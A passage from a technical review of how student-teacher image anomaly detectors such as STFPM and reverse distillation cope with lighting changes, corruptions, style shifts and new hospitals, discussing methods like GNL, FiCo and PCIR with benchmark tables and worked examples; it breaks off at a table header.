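Scores are easier to read after standardizing on source normal images, which means subtracting the mean score of those images and dividing by the standard deviation. For the four good nuts under the usual lamp, the mean is 0.13 and the standard deviation is about 0.022. The threshold of 0.20 becomes 3.1, and the good nuts under the new lamp, with every score up by 0.15, score between 5.4 and 8.0, so they still raise an alarm. Rescaling every image score in the same way can't change the order of the images or which ones exceed the rescaled threshold.

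Standardizing changes the order of the scores if the detector does it before combining layers or positions. Dividing each layer's values by their spread stops a noisy layer from dominating the sum. Doing the same at each position gives less weight to places such as the edge of a nut, where the student may match the teacher poorly even on good parts. But the statistics come from the source images, so a shift that raises the mismatch everywhere still looks like an anomaly.

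If the inspector has some known good nuts under the new lamp, standardizing each lamp's scores using that lamp's good nuts removes the offset. The good nuts then have the same scores under both lamps, the scratched nuts score at least 7.6, and the pooled AUROC returns to 1.0. The AUROC for detecting the shift falls to 0.5, because standardizing removes the difference that an input monitor uses to detect it. Standardizing would not fix the scrambled scores, because it doesn't change their order within the shifted set.

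### Testing many scores together

A slowly dimming lamp may raise the average score without pushing any single image over the threshold. Hodge and colleagues say engineers need to look for trends across sets of inputs as well as for individual unusual ones. They give sensor faults as one cause, such as a camera that blurs images or a worn mounting that vibrates.

Averaging scores over many images makes small shifts much easier to detect. Suppose scores for normal images follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, and a shift raises them all by 0.01. The shift-detection AUROC is only about 0.64 when comparing single images, but it rises to 0.96 with averages of 25 independent images and above 0.999 with averages of 100. However, averaging 100 images delays the alarm until a hundred nuts have passed. Consecutive images from one camera also tend to resemble each other, so a hundred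 of them usually carry less information than this calculation assumes.

The average score also rises when a worn tool starts scratching the nuts. The lowest scores in the batch can help distinguish this from a change in lighting. A new lamp can raise every score, including the lowest, but scratches on some nuts don't change the scores of the good ones. This check fails if the tool scratches every nut.

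A monitor can also update its evidence of a shift after each input instead of waiting for a full batch. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) does this with martingales, running totals that don't tend to grow while the inputs follow the same distribution. If such a total starts at 1 and can't become negative, the probability that it ever reaches 100 without a shift is at most 1%. The method runs two martingales and raises an alert when one reaches 100, which lets it distinguish a degraded sensor from a new environment. In repeated trials on images from the X-Plane flight simulator, it identified each shift correctly, raised no false alerts and needed fewer inputs than an earlier method.

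### Input monitoring for driving

Someone using a detector as an input monitor wants it to give higher scores to shifted normal images. Published tests of STFPM or reverse distillation in this role are hard to find, so the evidence comes from other detectors that use pretrained features.

The broadest test is by Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*. They take four families of large pretrained image networks (CLIP, DINO, DINOv2 and Grounding DINO) and use each to turn a whole street scene into a single feature vector. They then model the vectors of the training scenes in five ways. The simplest compares a new vector $f$ with the average training vector $\bar f$:

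$$c(x) = \cos(f, \bar f)$$

The most elaborate of these monitors fits a normalizing flow to the training vectors and scores a new vector by the probability density the flow assigns to it. A low density means the scene is unfamiliar. Unlike a student-teacher detector, none of these monitors produces an anomaly map.

In most tests, the training images and the source test images come from Cityscapes, a dataset of German street scenes. The altered images, which the monitor should flag, contain either unfamiliar objects, such as lost cargo on the road, or changed conditions, such as fog.

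Keser and colleagues report FPR95 as well as AUROC. In this field the source images are the "positives", so FPR95 is the share of altered images that the monitor accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of source images. Lower is better, and the threshold depends only on source images. Each cell below gives AUROC, then FPR95 as a percentage. The first two monitors are existing OOD methods that use the internals of a segmentation network, which labels every pixel of a street scene.

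| Change to the scene | Nearest neighbours | GradNorm | ImageNet ResNet-50 with flow | CLIP ResNet-50 with flow | Grounding DINO with flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real road hazards | 0.68 / 78% | 0.80 / 43% | 0.75 / 63% | 0.82 / 52% | 0.95 / 16% |
| Inserted objects | 0.49 / 91% | 0.45 / 94% | 0.87 / 74% | 0.92 / 57% | 0.99 / 2% |
| Dense synthetic fog | 0.57 / 88% | 0.98 / 6% | 0.93 / 25% | 0.86 / 53% | 1.00 / 0% |
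| Synthetic rain | 0.42 / 94% | 0.99 / 0% | 0.97 / 12% | 0.95 / 16% | 1.00 / 2% |

A monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss most of the altered images. CLIP's ResNet-50 has an AUROC of 0.92 on images with inserted objects but accepts 57% of those images at this threshold. Performance can also vary with the kind of change. GradNorm, which uses the segmentation network's gradients, is excellent at detecting fog and rain but worse than chance at detecting inserted objects.

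The ImageNet network detects fog and rain better than the CLIP network with a similar architecture. This is mildly encouraging for monitors based on STFPM or reverse distillation, which usually have an ImageNet teacher. But the figures don't apply directly to those monitors, because the flow measures how common a whole image's features are, while STFPM and reverse distillation measure the mismatch between student and teacher features.

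Even the best monitor, Grounding DINO with a flow, has trouble detecting mild changes. It accepted none of the scenes in dense synthetic fog but 36% of those in light fog. In a separate test, after training on clear-weather images from another dataset, ACDC, it accepted 8% of real foggy scenes, 4% of snowy ones and 2% of night scenes, but 35% of rainy ones. The real rainy scenes mostly show wet roads, which change the picture less than the drops on the lens in the synthetic rain.

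Keser and colleagues also checked whether the monitor's score predicts errors in the monitored system. They trained segmentation networks on Cityscapes and tested them on street scenes from India. They measured accuracy by mean intersection over union (mIoU), the overlap between the predicted and true regions averaged over classes. For a network with a ResNet-50 backbone, mIoU was 43.6% on all the Indian scenes, 44.7% on the three quarters that the monitor scored as most familiar, 46.9% on the most familiar half and 49.4% on the most familiar quarter. mIoU rose similarly for two other backbones.

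The monitor's ranking is therefore somewhat informative about errors, but discarding three quarters of the scenes gains less than 6 points. The experiment also ranks the Indian scenes against one another without applying the monitor's alarm threshold. With the threshold set to accept 95% of Cityscapes scenes, the monitor rejected essentially every Indian scene, including those the network segmented comparatively well.

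A detector can also do well on new domains but poorly on new classes within the old one. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, measured both with DINOv2 features on datasets that each contain one kind of image, such as tissue samples or satellite photographs. The FPR95 was 1.09% for images from other domains, but 81.21% for unseen classes from the same domain. Results on new domains also depend on how large the change is. In the driving benchmark, the largest DINOv2 network with a flow accepted 54% of the street scenes in dense fog.

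## Corrupted and restyled images

The easiest way to create a domain shift is to alter the images in an existing test set. Cao, Zhu and Pang did this for two of the four datasets in their benchmark; the other two already came in more than one style. They trained the detectors only on normal images in their original form, then used them to score test images with and without the change.

### The four datasets

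The benchmark has four altered copies of the MVTec AD test set, one each with changed brightness, changed contrast, defocus blur and Gaussian noise (random grain). MVTec AD is the only one of the four datasets with real defects. The other three use the new-class test.

CIFAR-10 gets the same four corruptions. For handwritten digits, the detector trains on grey MNIST images and is tested on both MNIST and MNIST-M, which shows digits on coloured backgrounds. The last dataset, PACS, contains 9,991 photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches from seven classes, including dogs, guitars and houses. A detector trained on photographs of dogs should accept a sketch of a dog and reject a sketch of a guitar.

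The paper reports a separate AUROC for each test set, and the code is consistent with this. Separate scripts generate the corrupted images. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2024) adapted the code for their own detector in *Filter or Compensate*, and their instructions keep each corrupted copy of MVTec AD in its own folder. Each AUROC for shifted images therefore almost certainly excludes the source images, so a uniform rise in the shifted images' scores would not affect it.

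### From almost no loss to near chance

The table gives the AUROC of reverse distillation and of Salehi and colleagues' student-teacher detector, which later papers call KD or KDAD. KDAD is the detector in the comparison most closely related to STFPM.

| Test images | Reverse distillation | Salehi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD, original | 0.986 | 0.855 |
| Brightness | 0.965 | 0.838 |
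| Contrast | 0.941 | 0.640 |
| Blur | 0.989 | 0.842 |
| Noise | 0.901 | 0.820 |
| CIFAR-10, original | 0.846 | 0.842 |
| Brightness | 0.759 | 0.759 |
| Contrast | 0.653 | 0.644 |
| Blur | 0.667 | 0.635 |
| Noise | 0.588 | 0.569 |
| PACS, photographs | 0.815 | 0.882 |
| Art paintings | 0.611 | 0.629 |
| Cartoons | 0.603 | 0.626 |
| Sketches | 0.551 | 0.514 |

Reverse distillation loses at most 8.5 points on MVTec AD but almost 41 on the digits, from 0.989 on grey images to 0.581 on coloured backgrounds. On sketches it does little better than guessing. The 0.3-point gain from blur is no larger than the differences between published runs of the same detector, so it is probably noise.

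Salehi and colleagues' detector has a different weakness on MVTec AD. Its score falls by 21.5 points when contrast changes but by only 3.5 when noise is added. Reverse distillation's score falls by 4.5 points when contrast changes. One plausible reason for the difference is that the loss in Salehi and colleagues' detector compares the lengths of feature vectors as well as their directions, while reverse distillation doesn't use length when scoring a new image. A change of contrast may strengthen or weaken features across the whole image. But the two detectors also have different teachers and students, so the benchmark results can't confirm this explanation.

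Other kinds of detector can be more fragile. SimpleNet trains a small network to tell normal features from artificially disturbed ones. In tests by Chen and colleagues, its AUROC fell from 0.994 on the original MVTec AD images to 0.717 when the contrast was changed. But PatchCore, which compares a new image with stored features of normal images, averaged 0.957 over the five test sets, about the same as reverse distillation.

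RD++ had an AUROC of 0.844 on the noisy images, almost 6 points below the detector it was meant to improve. This may be because RD++ is trained to remove artificial noise from the features before they reach the student, while the teacher's own features still contain the noise. The teacher's and student's features would then differ wherever a picture of a good part is grainy, so a change meant to reduce missed anomalies would cause more false alarms.

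### Why the loss varies so much

A simple model shows how a shift can scramble the order of the scores. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, an anomaly raises the score by $\Delta$ on average, and the shift adds an amount that varies from image to image with standard deviation $\tau$. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2(\sigma^2+\tau^2)}}\right)$$

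where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. The average size of the shift doesn't appear in the formula. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\Delta = 3$, the AUROC is 0.98 when the shift affects every image equally ($\tau = 0$). It falls to 0.93 for $\tau = 1$, to 0.70 for $\tau = 4$ and to 0.58 for $\tau = 10$. In the last case the anomalies still raise the score by as much as before, but the variation between normal images hides them.

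The MVTec AD corruptions come close to the harmless case. Images within a category look much alike, so the same brightness change should raise their scores by similar amounts. Noise affects scores less evenly. If the image score is the maximum of the anomaly map, a single patch of strong noise can determine it, and the strength of the worst patch differs from image to image.

The coloured digits are at the other extreme. A student that has seen only plain backgrounds will produce the wrong features for most of an MNIST-M image, and the size of the error depends on the background. Deng and Li score new classes by summing the anomaly map, so errors across the whole background add to the score, while the shape of the digit affects only part of the image.

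A shift can also reduce $\Delta$ itself. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so blur or grain can destroy much of what distinguishes a cat from a dog. Sketches lack most of the colour and texture of photographs, and a student trained on photographs of dogs has never had to reproduce features of line drawings, whether of dogs or guitars. The AUROC alone doesn't show whether the shift has reduced $\Delta$ or only made it harder to detect.

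### Training the student to ignore the shift

Cao, Zhu and Pang first adapted existing OOD generalization methods to anomaly detection, with poor results that they attribute to the lack of labelled anomalies. They then developed generalized normality learning (GNL), which changes both the training and the scoring of reverse distillation. Some later papers call the method ADShift, the name of its code.

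During training, GNL makes several altered copies of each normal image. It uses greyscale conversion and AugMix, a recipe that chains and blends simple random alterations. The original image goes through the usual reverse-distillation loss. Two further losses compare it with its copies:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GNL}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RD}} + \sum_{n}\bigl[1-\cos(z, z_n)\bigr] + \sum_{n}\bigl[1-\cos(f_D, f_{D,n})\bigr]$$

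Here $z$ is the bottleneck's code for the original image, and $z_n$ is its code for the $n$-th copy. The student's final, most detailed outputs for the same two images are $f_D$ and $f_{D,n}$. The losses are zero when the original's code and output point in the same direction as those of its copies, so minimizing them trains the bottleneck to discard whatever the alterations changed.

This is similar to the objective the bottleneck lacks, but it covers only changes in appearance. None of the copies contain defects such as scratches, so the bottleneck isn't trained to discard them.

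Another problem is that the fixed teacher's features still change with the lamp. Suppose its vector at some position is $(3,4)$ under the usual lamp and $(4,3)$ under a new one. A student whose output doesn't depend on the lamp gives $(3,4)$ both times, so a good nut under the new lamp has a mismatch of 0.04.

### Matching sorted values

When GNL scores a new image, it moves the teacher's features for that image towards those of a normal training image. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) developed the technique it uses, in *Exact Feature Distribution Matching for Arbitrary Style Transfer and Domain Generalization*, partly for redrawing one picture in the style of another.

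The technique works on one channel at a time, where a channel is one entry of the feature vector read across all positions. It replaces the lowest value in the new image's channel with the lowest value in the training image's channel, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on. Suppose a channel has three positions, with values $(1,5,3)$ in the new image and $(10,30,20)$ in the training image.

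1. The 1 is the lowest new value, so it becomes 10.
2. The 3 is in the middle and becomes 20.
3. The 5 is the highest and becomes 30.

Putting each value back in its place gives $(10,30,20)$. GNL doesn't replace the features completely but blends the old and matched values. With equal weights, the result is

$$\tfrac12(1,5,3)+\tfrac12(10,30,20) = (5.5,\ 17.5,\ 11.5)$$

Full matching cancels any change that preserves the order of the values within each channel. If a dimmer lamp halved the new image's values to $(0.5, 2.5, 1.5)$, their order would stay the same and the matched values would still be $(10,30,20)$. Equal blending gives $(5.25, 16.25, 10.75)$, which halves the lamp's effect. Noise can change the order, and matching then puts the training image's values in the wrong places.

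GNL needs a normal training image to score each new image. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2025) object in *Robust Distribution Alignment for Industrial Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* that privacy rules or limited storage may make this impractical. GNL also picks the training image at random, so a nut's score can depend on which image is picked.

### What GNL gains and costs

The last column compares GNL with reverse distillation, in points of AUROC.

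| Test images | GNL | Change |
|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD, original | 0.980 | −0.6 |
| Brightness | 0.974 | +0.9 |
| Contrast | 0.975 | +3.4 |
| Blur | 0.978 | −1.1 |
| Noise | 0.941 | +4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, original | 0.823 | −2.3 |
| Brightness | 0.779 | +2.0 |
| Contrast | 0.661 | +0.8 |
| Blur | 0.640 | −2.7 |
| Noise | 0.615 | +2.7 |
| PACS, photographs | 0.877 | +6.2 |
| Art paintings | 0.656 | +4.5 |
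| Cartoons | 0.680 | +7.7 |
| Sketches | 0.624 | +7.3 |

On MVTec AD, GNL lowers the score by 0.6 points on unaltered images and raises it by 3 to 4 points on the two hardest corruptions. It therefore seems worth using in a factory that expects such changes, but not in one with stable lighting. On CIFAR-10 the gains and losses nearly cancel, raising the average over the five test sets by only 0.1 points.

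The PACS gains are the largest, but GNL's AUROC rises almost as much on ordinary photographs as on the other three styles. Moving from photographs to those styles lowers AUROC by an average of 22.7 points for reverse distillation and 22.4 for GNL. Training with altered copies seems to have improved detection on PACS in general, while a change of style still reduces accuracy about as much as before.

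### Harsher corruptions

Liao and colleagues repeated the comparison on MVTec AD with each corruption at the strongest of five levels.

| Corruption | Salehi and colleagues | Reverse distillation | GNL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.722 | 0.781 | 0.833 |
| Blur | 0.793 | 0.895 | 0.952 |
| Brightness | 0.710 | 0.866 | 0.936 |
| Contrast | 0.477 | 0.620 | 0.865 |

Reverse distillation's AUROC with changed contrast is 32 points lower here than in the original benchmark. Liao and colleagues tested on only 80% of the images, but that can hardly explain the gap, so the original corruptions were probably much milder. The small losses in the first table therefore don't prove that reverse distillation tolerates bad lighting. Liao and colleagues also varied the noise strength from level 1 to level 5, and GNL's AUROC fell as the noise grew.

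GNL's advantage is 24.5 points for contrast, compared with 5 to 7 for the other corruptions. Liao and colleagues attribute this to GNL's training, which included an automatic contrast adjustment and so resembled this part of the test. They report that GNL's performance drops when the image alterations used in training don't represent the real shift well.

Matching is a second possible cause. Lowering a picture's contrast mostly preserves the order of its pixel values, and matching can largely undo a change that also preserves order in the features. Separating the two causes would require running GNL once without the contrast adjustment and once without the matching. Whichever is the cause, a factory can't count on the same help with a shift that nobody anticipated.

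The results were worse on Real-IAD, an industrial dataset with 30 kinds of object. GNL scored 0.834 on unaltered images, 2.7 points below reverse distillation. It scored higher than reverse distillation on images with altered noise (0.688 against 0.566), brightness or contrast, but lower on blurred images (0.738 against 0.796). None of these scores on corrupted images is high enough for reliable inspection.

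### Can matching erase a defect?

Matching makes the features of a new image more like those of a normal one, so it can also remove signs of a defect. Suppose a channel has the values $(2,3,4,5)$ on a good nut, and a scratch changes them to $(2,3,4,50)$. Full matching turns the 50 back into 5, which removes the scratch from this channel. Equal blending gives 27.5, which keeps half of the excess.

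The result is different when the scratch is at a position where good nuts have a low value. If it changes the channel to $(50,3,4,5)$, full matching gives $(5,2,3,4)$. The first position is still too high, so the defect remains visible but much weaker. The other three positions are now slightly wrong even though the metal there is sound. Matching removes how strongly a defect affects a channel but keeps the defect's rank among the positions, so detection depends on whether that rank is unusual.

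Matching can also create a mismatch on a good part. Suppose the part covers one position in the new image and two in the training image, and a channel has the values $(10,11,12,40)$ in the new image and $(10,11,39,40)$ in the training image. Full matching then raises the third position, which is background in the new image, from 12 to 39, nearly the value for the part. This should matter little for MVTec AD, whose products mostly fill the same area of each picture. It could matter more when the camera moves or when the normal class is as varied as photographs of dogs.

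It is unclear how often any of this happens in practice. GNL's small drop in performance on unaltered MVTec AD images could come from a few erased defects, but it could equally come from training the student on altered copies.

Experiments with another kind of detector suggest that the risk is real. Liao and colleagues' detector compares each patch of a new image with stored features of normal patches. To adapt to a shift, it pairs patches from shifted images with stored ones and adjusts the network to bring each pair closer together. Some shifted images contain defects, and pulling a defective patch towards a normal one makes it harder to detect. In one batch, the detector paired 176 of the 376 anomalous patches with normal ones. Adding altered copies of the shifted images to the batch cut this to 61.

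A cruder alignment method fitted a bell curve to the features of each set and brought the two curves together. It lowered AUROC on the noisy MVTec AD images to 0.590, from 0.802 without adaptation. Liao and colleagues attribute this drop mainly to the bell curve being too simple for such features, so erased defects may be only part of the cause.

### FiCo puts the shift back

Chen and colleagues argue that GNL leaves the teacher and student misaligned. GNL trains the student to give the same output when an image's appearance changes, but the teacher's output still changes, as in the example of $(3,4)$ and $(4,3)$. The detector can then flag this difference as a defect. Their method, FiCo (for "filter or compensate"), keeps GNL's matching step and adds two modules to the training.

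The compensation module follows each block of the student. It computes a correction $C_k$ from the block's output $f_{D_k}$ and adds it:

$$f_{F_k} = f_{D_k} + C_k(f_{D_k})$$

Training compares this corrected output with the teacher's features for the same image. It uses both originals and altered copies, but gives the copies one-twentieth the weight. In the example, the student's block would still produce $(3,4)$ under the new lamp, and the correction would add $(1,-1)$ to reach the teacher's $(4,3)$.

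The filter module is meant to limit these corrections to appearance. It starts from the correction after the student's last block, where the features describe edges and colours. It converts this correction to the grid sizes of the earlier blocks and penalizes its squared difference from the corrections made there. Another loss keeps the last correction similar in direction for an image and its altered copies. After training, FiCo discards the filter module and keeps the corrections.

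Two parts of FiCo's design conflict. GNL's consistency losses, which FiCo retains, train the student's last block to give the same output under both lamps. If they succeeded perfectly, the correction after that block would receive the same input both times and could not produce the teacher's two different vectors. The correction can compensate for the lamp only to the extent that information about it remains in the block's output despite these losses, and information about a scratch could remain there too.

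Chen and colleagues show anomaly maps that count against this worry. Both defects and shifted regions stand out before the correction, but mostly the defects remain after it. However, these maps are a few selected examples, and the PACS ablation is less encouraging for compensation alone.

| Version | Photographs | Art | Cartoons | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNL, rerun by Chen and colleagues | 0.875 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.581 | 0.697 |
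| With compensation | 0.882 | 0.642 | 0.690 | 0.592 | 0.701 |
| With compensation and filter | 0.895 | 0.655 | 0.705 | 0.616 | 0.717 |
| Full FiCo | 0.897 | 0.676 | 0.709 | 0.623 | 0.726 |

Compensation directly addresses the supposed misalignment, but it raises AUROC by only about half a point on average and slightly lowers it on art paintings. Most of the improvement comes with the filter and the last loss. FiCo still scores an average of 22.8 points lower on the other styles than on photographs, which is within a tenth of a point of the gap for reverse distillation.

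These averages cover classes with very different results. With houses as the normal class, FiCo's AUROC is 0.991 on photographs and 0.749 on sketches. With people, it is 0.994 on photographs but 0.451 on sketches, so FiCo tends to score a sketch of a person as more anomalous than a sketch of something else. With guitars, it is higher on cartoons (0.855) than on photographs (0.790), but falls to 0.464 on sketches.

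On MVTec AD, FiCo is ahead of GNL on every test set.

| Test images | GNL, published | GNL, rerun | FiCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.980 | 0.977 | 0.988 |
| Brightness | 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.979 |
| Contrast | 0.975 | 0.965 | 0.979 |
| Blur | 0.978 | 0.970 | 0.985 |
| Noise | 0.941 | 0.937 | 0.950 |

Chen and colleagues report that FiCo's average gain over the four corruptions is 1.2 points over their own rerun of GNL and 0.6 points over GNL's published figures. Noise remains the hardest corruption, and FiCo's AUROC under it ranges from 1.0 in the best product categories to 0.746 in the worst. On CIFAR-10, FiCo averages 0.711 over the five test sets, compared with 0.703 for reverse distillation, but it is 4 points worse on unaltered images.

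The extra modules add little time. On an older graphics card, FiCo took 46 milliseconds per image, compared with 41 for GNL and 31 for RD++. Its training is much shorter than RD++'s, with 20 passes through the data instead of 280.

FiCo's lead over GNL may not extend beyond artificial changes. Cao, Nghiem and colleagues ran both detectors on two datasets of real changes in imaging conditions, where GNL scored 0.747 and 0.713 and FiCo scored 0.601 and 0.689. In their reruns on unaltered images, FiCo scored slightly higher than GNL on MVTec AD (0.977 against 0.970) but lower on VisA (0.889 against 0.946).

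## Other hospitals and other backgrounds

Images from another hospital may differ in stain, scanner and patients all at once, and nobody can list every difference as they could after deliberately brightening or blurring a test set. Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts*, tested STFPM and reverse distillation under such conditions, using images of tissue from unfamiliar hospitals, birds against unusual backgrounds and clothing in altered styles.

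### Shortcuts in normal-only training

If all the slides from one hospital are pale pink, a detector trained only on that hospital's healthy tissue can't learn which property matters, being healthy or being pale pink, because every example has both. A classifier trained on healthy and cancerous slides could at least learn that colour doesn't separate the two. Researchers use the term shortcut learning for a model's reliance on a property that merely happens to accompany the right answer.

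Carvalho and colleagues give the example of a detector that monitors bank transactions, most of which take place during business hours. If it relies on the time of day, it will miss a fraud at noon and flag an honest customer who banks at night. A tissue detector that relies on colour could likewise miss a small tumour in tissue with the usual stain and flag healthy tissue with a new stain.

They divide an image into content, $X_a$, which determines whether the image is an anomaly, and style, $X_e$, which depends on the environment $E$, such as the hospital or the background. A detector should respond to the content and ignore the style, but it can't tell them apart if it is trained on only one environment.

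### Invariant and informative features

The features $Z$ that a detector computes should therefore meet two requirements. They should be invariant, meaning that a change of environment leaves their distribution the same:

$$p(Z \mid do(E=e)) = p(Z \mid do(E=e'))$$

The $do$ means that someone sets the environment, as if the same tissue had gone to a different laboratory. The features should also be informative, keeping as much information about the image as possible. Invariance alone is not enough, because a network that outputs the same vector for every image is perfectly invariant but cannot detect anomalies.

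Carvalho and colleagues illustrate this with points that have three coordinates. A point is normal if its first two coordinates are equal and lie between 0 and 1. The third coordinate is the environment, which is 0 for every training point and does not affect whether a point is normal. At a new site, where the third coordinate is 1, the point $(1,1,1)$ is therefore normal and $(1,2,1)$ is an anomaly.

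Suppose a detector scores each point by its distance from the nearest normal training point, using only some of the coordinates. The last column adds a milder anomaly at the training site.

| Coordinates used | Normal, new site (1, 1, 1) | Anomaly, new site (1, 2, 1) | Anomaly, training site (0.5, 0.9, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First and second | 0 | 1 | 0.28 |
| All three | 1 | 1.41 | 0.28 |

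The first coordinate is invariant but not informative enough, so both anomalies get the same score as the normal point. All three coordinates together are informative, but the third is not invariant, so the normal point at the new site scores higher than the anomaly at the training site. Only the first two coordinates together meet both requirements.

Alignment is harder in a student-teacher detector because it compares two sets of features. The teacher's features must distinguish anomalies from normal images, since later alignment can't recover a difference they don't contain. Making only the student invariant to the stain isn't enough because, as with GNL, the teacher's features still change with it.

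### Tissue from new hospitals

The Camelyon17 dataset contains microscope images of lymph nodes from five hospitals, cut into patches of 96 by 96 pixels. Some patches contain tumour tissue. Carvalho and colleagues trained on tumour-free patches from three of the hospitals and tested on patches from all five. The table shows AUROC, averaged over five training runs.

| Test hospital | STFPM | Reverse distillation |
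|---|---|---|
| First training hospital | 0.854 | 0.830 |
| Second training hospital | 0.873 | 0.866 |
| Third training hospital | 0.782 | 0.781 |
| First new hospital | 0.771 | 0.707 |
| Second new hospital | 0.735 | 0.710 |

On average, STFPM scores about 8 points lower on the new hospitals than on the training hospitals, and reverse distillation about 12 points lower. Unfamiliarity may not explain the whole drop, because the hospitals evidently also differ in how hard their tumours are to detect. STFPM does almost as badly on the third training hospital as on the first new one. The evidence of a shift is clearer for reverse distillation, which scores about 7 points lower on each new hospital than on its worst training hospital.

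A fairer comparison would keep the test hospital the same and vary whether the detector had trained on its images. Carvalho and colleagues trained a second set of detectors on images from only two hospitals, which might have allowed this comparison for the third hospital. But their appendix gives identical figures for that experiment and for a test on handwritten digits, so at least one of the two tables must be wrong.

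STFPM scores higher than reverse distillation at every hospital, although reverse distillation is well ahead on MVTec AD. Carvalho and colleagues tried several teacher networks for each detector and found that a ResNet-18 worked best for STFPM and a WideResNet50 for reverse distillation. A detector's lead on factory defects therefore poorly predicts how well it will do on tissue.

Each AUROC compares patches from the same hospital, so it doesn't show how many healthy patches from a new hospital would score above a threshold set at the old hospitals.

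### Birds and clothing

Waterbirds is a dataset of land birds and water birds, each shown against land or water. Carvalho and colleagues say they treat the water birds as normal and the land birds as anomalies. Of the 3,682 training images, 3,498 have a land background and only 184 a water background. On test images with land backgrounds, STFPM had an AUROC of 0.699 and reverse distillation 0.673. With water backgrounds, these fell to 0.630 and 0.617.

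Both detectors were already weak on the common background. They compare features across the whole picture, and the kind of bird affects only part of it. One training image in twenty had a water background, so the drop of 6 or 7 points doesn't show how the detectors would perform on an entirely new background.

The clothing test uses two classes from Fashion-MNIST, one normal and one anomalous. The training images come in two styles that differ in every factor altered in the test images. Carvalho and colleagues altered these factors one at a time, keeping the earlier changes.

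| Changes to the test images | STFPM | Reverse distillation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.752 | 0.737 |
| Hue | 0.530 | 0.660 |
| Hue and texture | 0.526 | 0.655 |
| Hue, texture and lightness | 0.526 | 0.582 |
| Hue, texture, lightness and position | 0.516 | 0.543 |

A change of hue alone brings STFPM close to chance, so further changes can lower its performance only slightly. Reverse distillation declines more gradually but ends up almost as low. Texture seems to affect reverse distillation least, though this could depend on the order of the changes, because every test image with altered texture also has altered hue. As with the tissue images, the two detectors have different teachers, so their different responses to hue may not come from the direction of distillation.

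### Aligning features between sites

To make the features more invariant, Carvalho and colleagues start from a condition that invariant features must satisfy. If the hospital and the presence of disease are unrelated, the features must have the same distribution at every hospital. If they are related, for instance because one hospital treats more cancer patients, the distributions must match separately for normal images and for anomalies. Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee invariance.

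Training has no anomalies, so only the half of the condition that concerns normal images can be enforced. Partial conditional invariant regularization (PCIR) does this by adding a penalty to the detector's usual loss:

$$\Omega_{\text{PCIR}} = \sum_{e \neq e'} \text{MMD}\bigl(p(Z \mid W{=}0, E{=}e),\; p(Z \mid W{=}0, E{=}e')\bigr)$$

Here $W=0$ means that the image is normal, and the sum covers every pair of training sites. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two distributions are. One way to calculate its square uses a similarity $k$ between pairs of features, averaged within each site and between the sites:

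$$\text{MMD}^2 = \operatorname{avg}\,k(a,a') + \operatorname{avg}\,k(b,b') - 2\operatorname{avg}\,k(a,b)$$

Suppose a feature has the values 1 and 3 on two images from site A, and 0 and 4 on two images from site B. Both sites have a mean of 2, so comparing means shows no difference. With $k(a,b)=\exp(-(a-b)^2/2)$ as the similarity, the average similarity is about 0.57 within A, 0.50 within B and 0.31 between them, counting each image's similarity to itself. The squared MMD is then about 0.45. It would be zero if both sites had the same two values.

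The penalty requires every training image to be labeled with its site. These labels are much easier to get than a pathologist's diagnosis, but many datasets lack them, and with images from only one site the sum is empty and the penalty has no effect. GNL avoids this requirement by creating altered copies of the training images. Carvalho and colleagues reply that people can only simulate changes they know about. A program can imitate a different stain, but not a patient population with different ages and other illnesses.

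Too large a penalty also hurts detection, because the easiest way to make all sites look alike is to give every image the same features. Carvalho and colleagues tried penalty weights from 0.001 to 100 and found that AUROC rose and then fell as the weight increased. A hospital with no labelled tumours would have to guess the best weight.

The next table compares each detector with and without PCIR.

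| Test images | STFPM | STFPM with PCIR | Reverse distillation | Reverse distillation with PCIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First new hospital | 0.771 | 0.782 | 0.707 | 0.714 |
| Second new hospital | 0.735 | 0.759 | 0.710 | 0.715 |
| Birds, land background | 0.699 | 0.724 | 0.673 | 0.734 |
| Birds, water background | 0.630 | 0.698 | 0.617 | 0.723 |
| Clothing, hue changed | 0.530 | 0.601 | 0.660 | 0.689 |
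| Clothing, all four changes | 0.516 | 0.546 | 0.543 | 0.564 |

On birds against water, reverse distillation gains almost 11 points and scores almost as high as it does on birds against land. On the new hospitals it gains less than one point, although the gains given in the paper's text are 2% to 8%. That gain is also much smaller than the standard deviation between training runs, which was 2 to 3 points.

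The most likely reason is that only the hospital test uses domains absent from training. In the bird test, PCIR aligns land and water backgrounds during training, and the test images have the same two backgrounds. In the hospital test, it aligns data from three hospitals, and the detector is then tested on images from two others. Removing the differences between three known stains does not necessarily remove the difference between those stains and a fourth.

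The fixed teacher may also limit the gain, since PCIR can change only the trained parts of the detector. Carvalho and colleagues tested four other detectors. Three of them train the main network that computes their features, and PCIR raised their AUROC by 2 to 6 points, averaged over the two new hospitals. The fourth, CFA, adds a trainable module to a pretrained network and gained almost nothing. But reverse distillation gained more than any other detector on Waterbirds, so a fixed teacher can't be the whole explanation.

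Another limitation of the method is that aligning normal images makes anomalies comparable across sites only if style affects normal and anomalous images in the same way. Carvalho and colleagues expect this to hold for something like a background colour, which is unrelated to the digit in front of it. It could fail for tissue if tumours take up a stain differently from healthy cells.

### A second test of reverse distillation

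Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025), in *A Contrastive Teacher-Student Framework for Novelty Detection under Style Shifts*, tested reverse distillation on 12 pairs of datasets. The two datasets in each pair have the same kind of normal image and anomaly but differ in style. The table shows the AUROC of reverse distillation and of the paper's proposed detector on six of the pairs.

| Original images | Shifted images | Reverse distillation, original | Reverse distillation, shifted | New detector, shifted |
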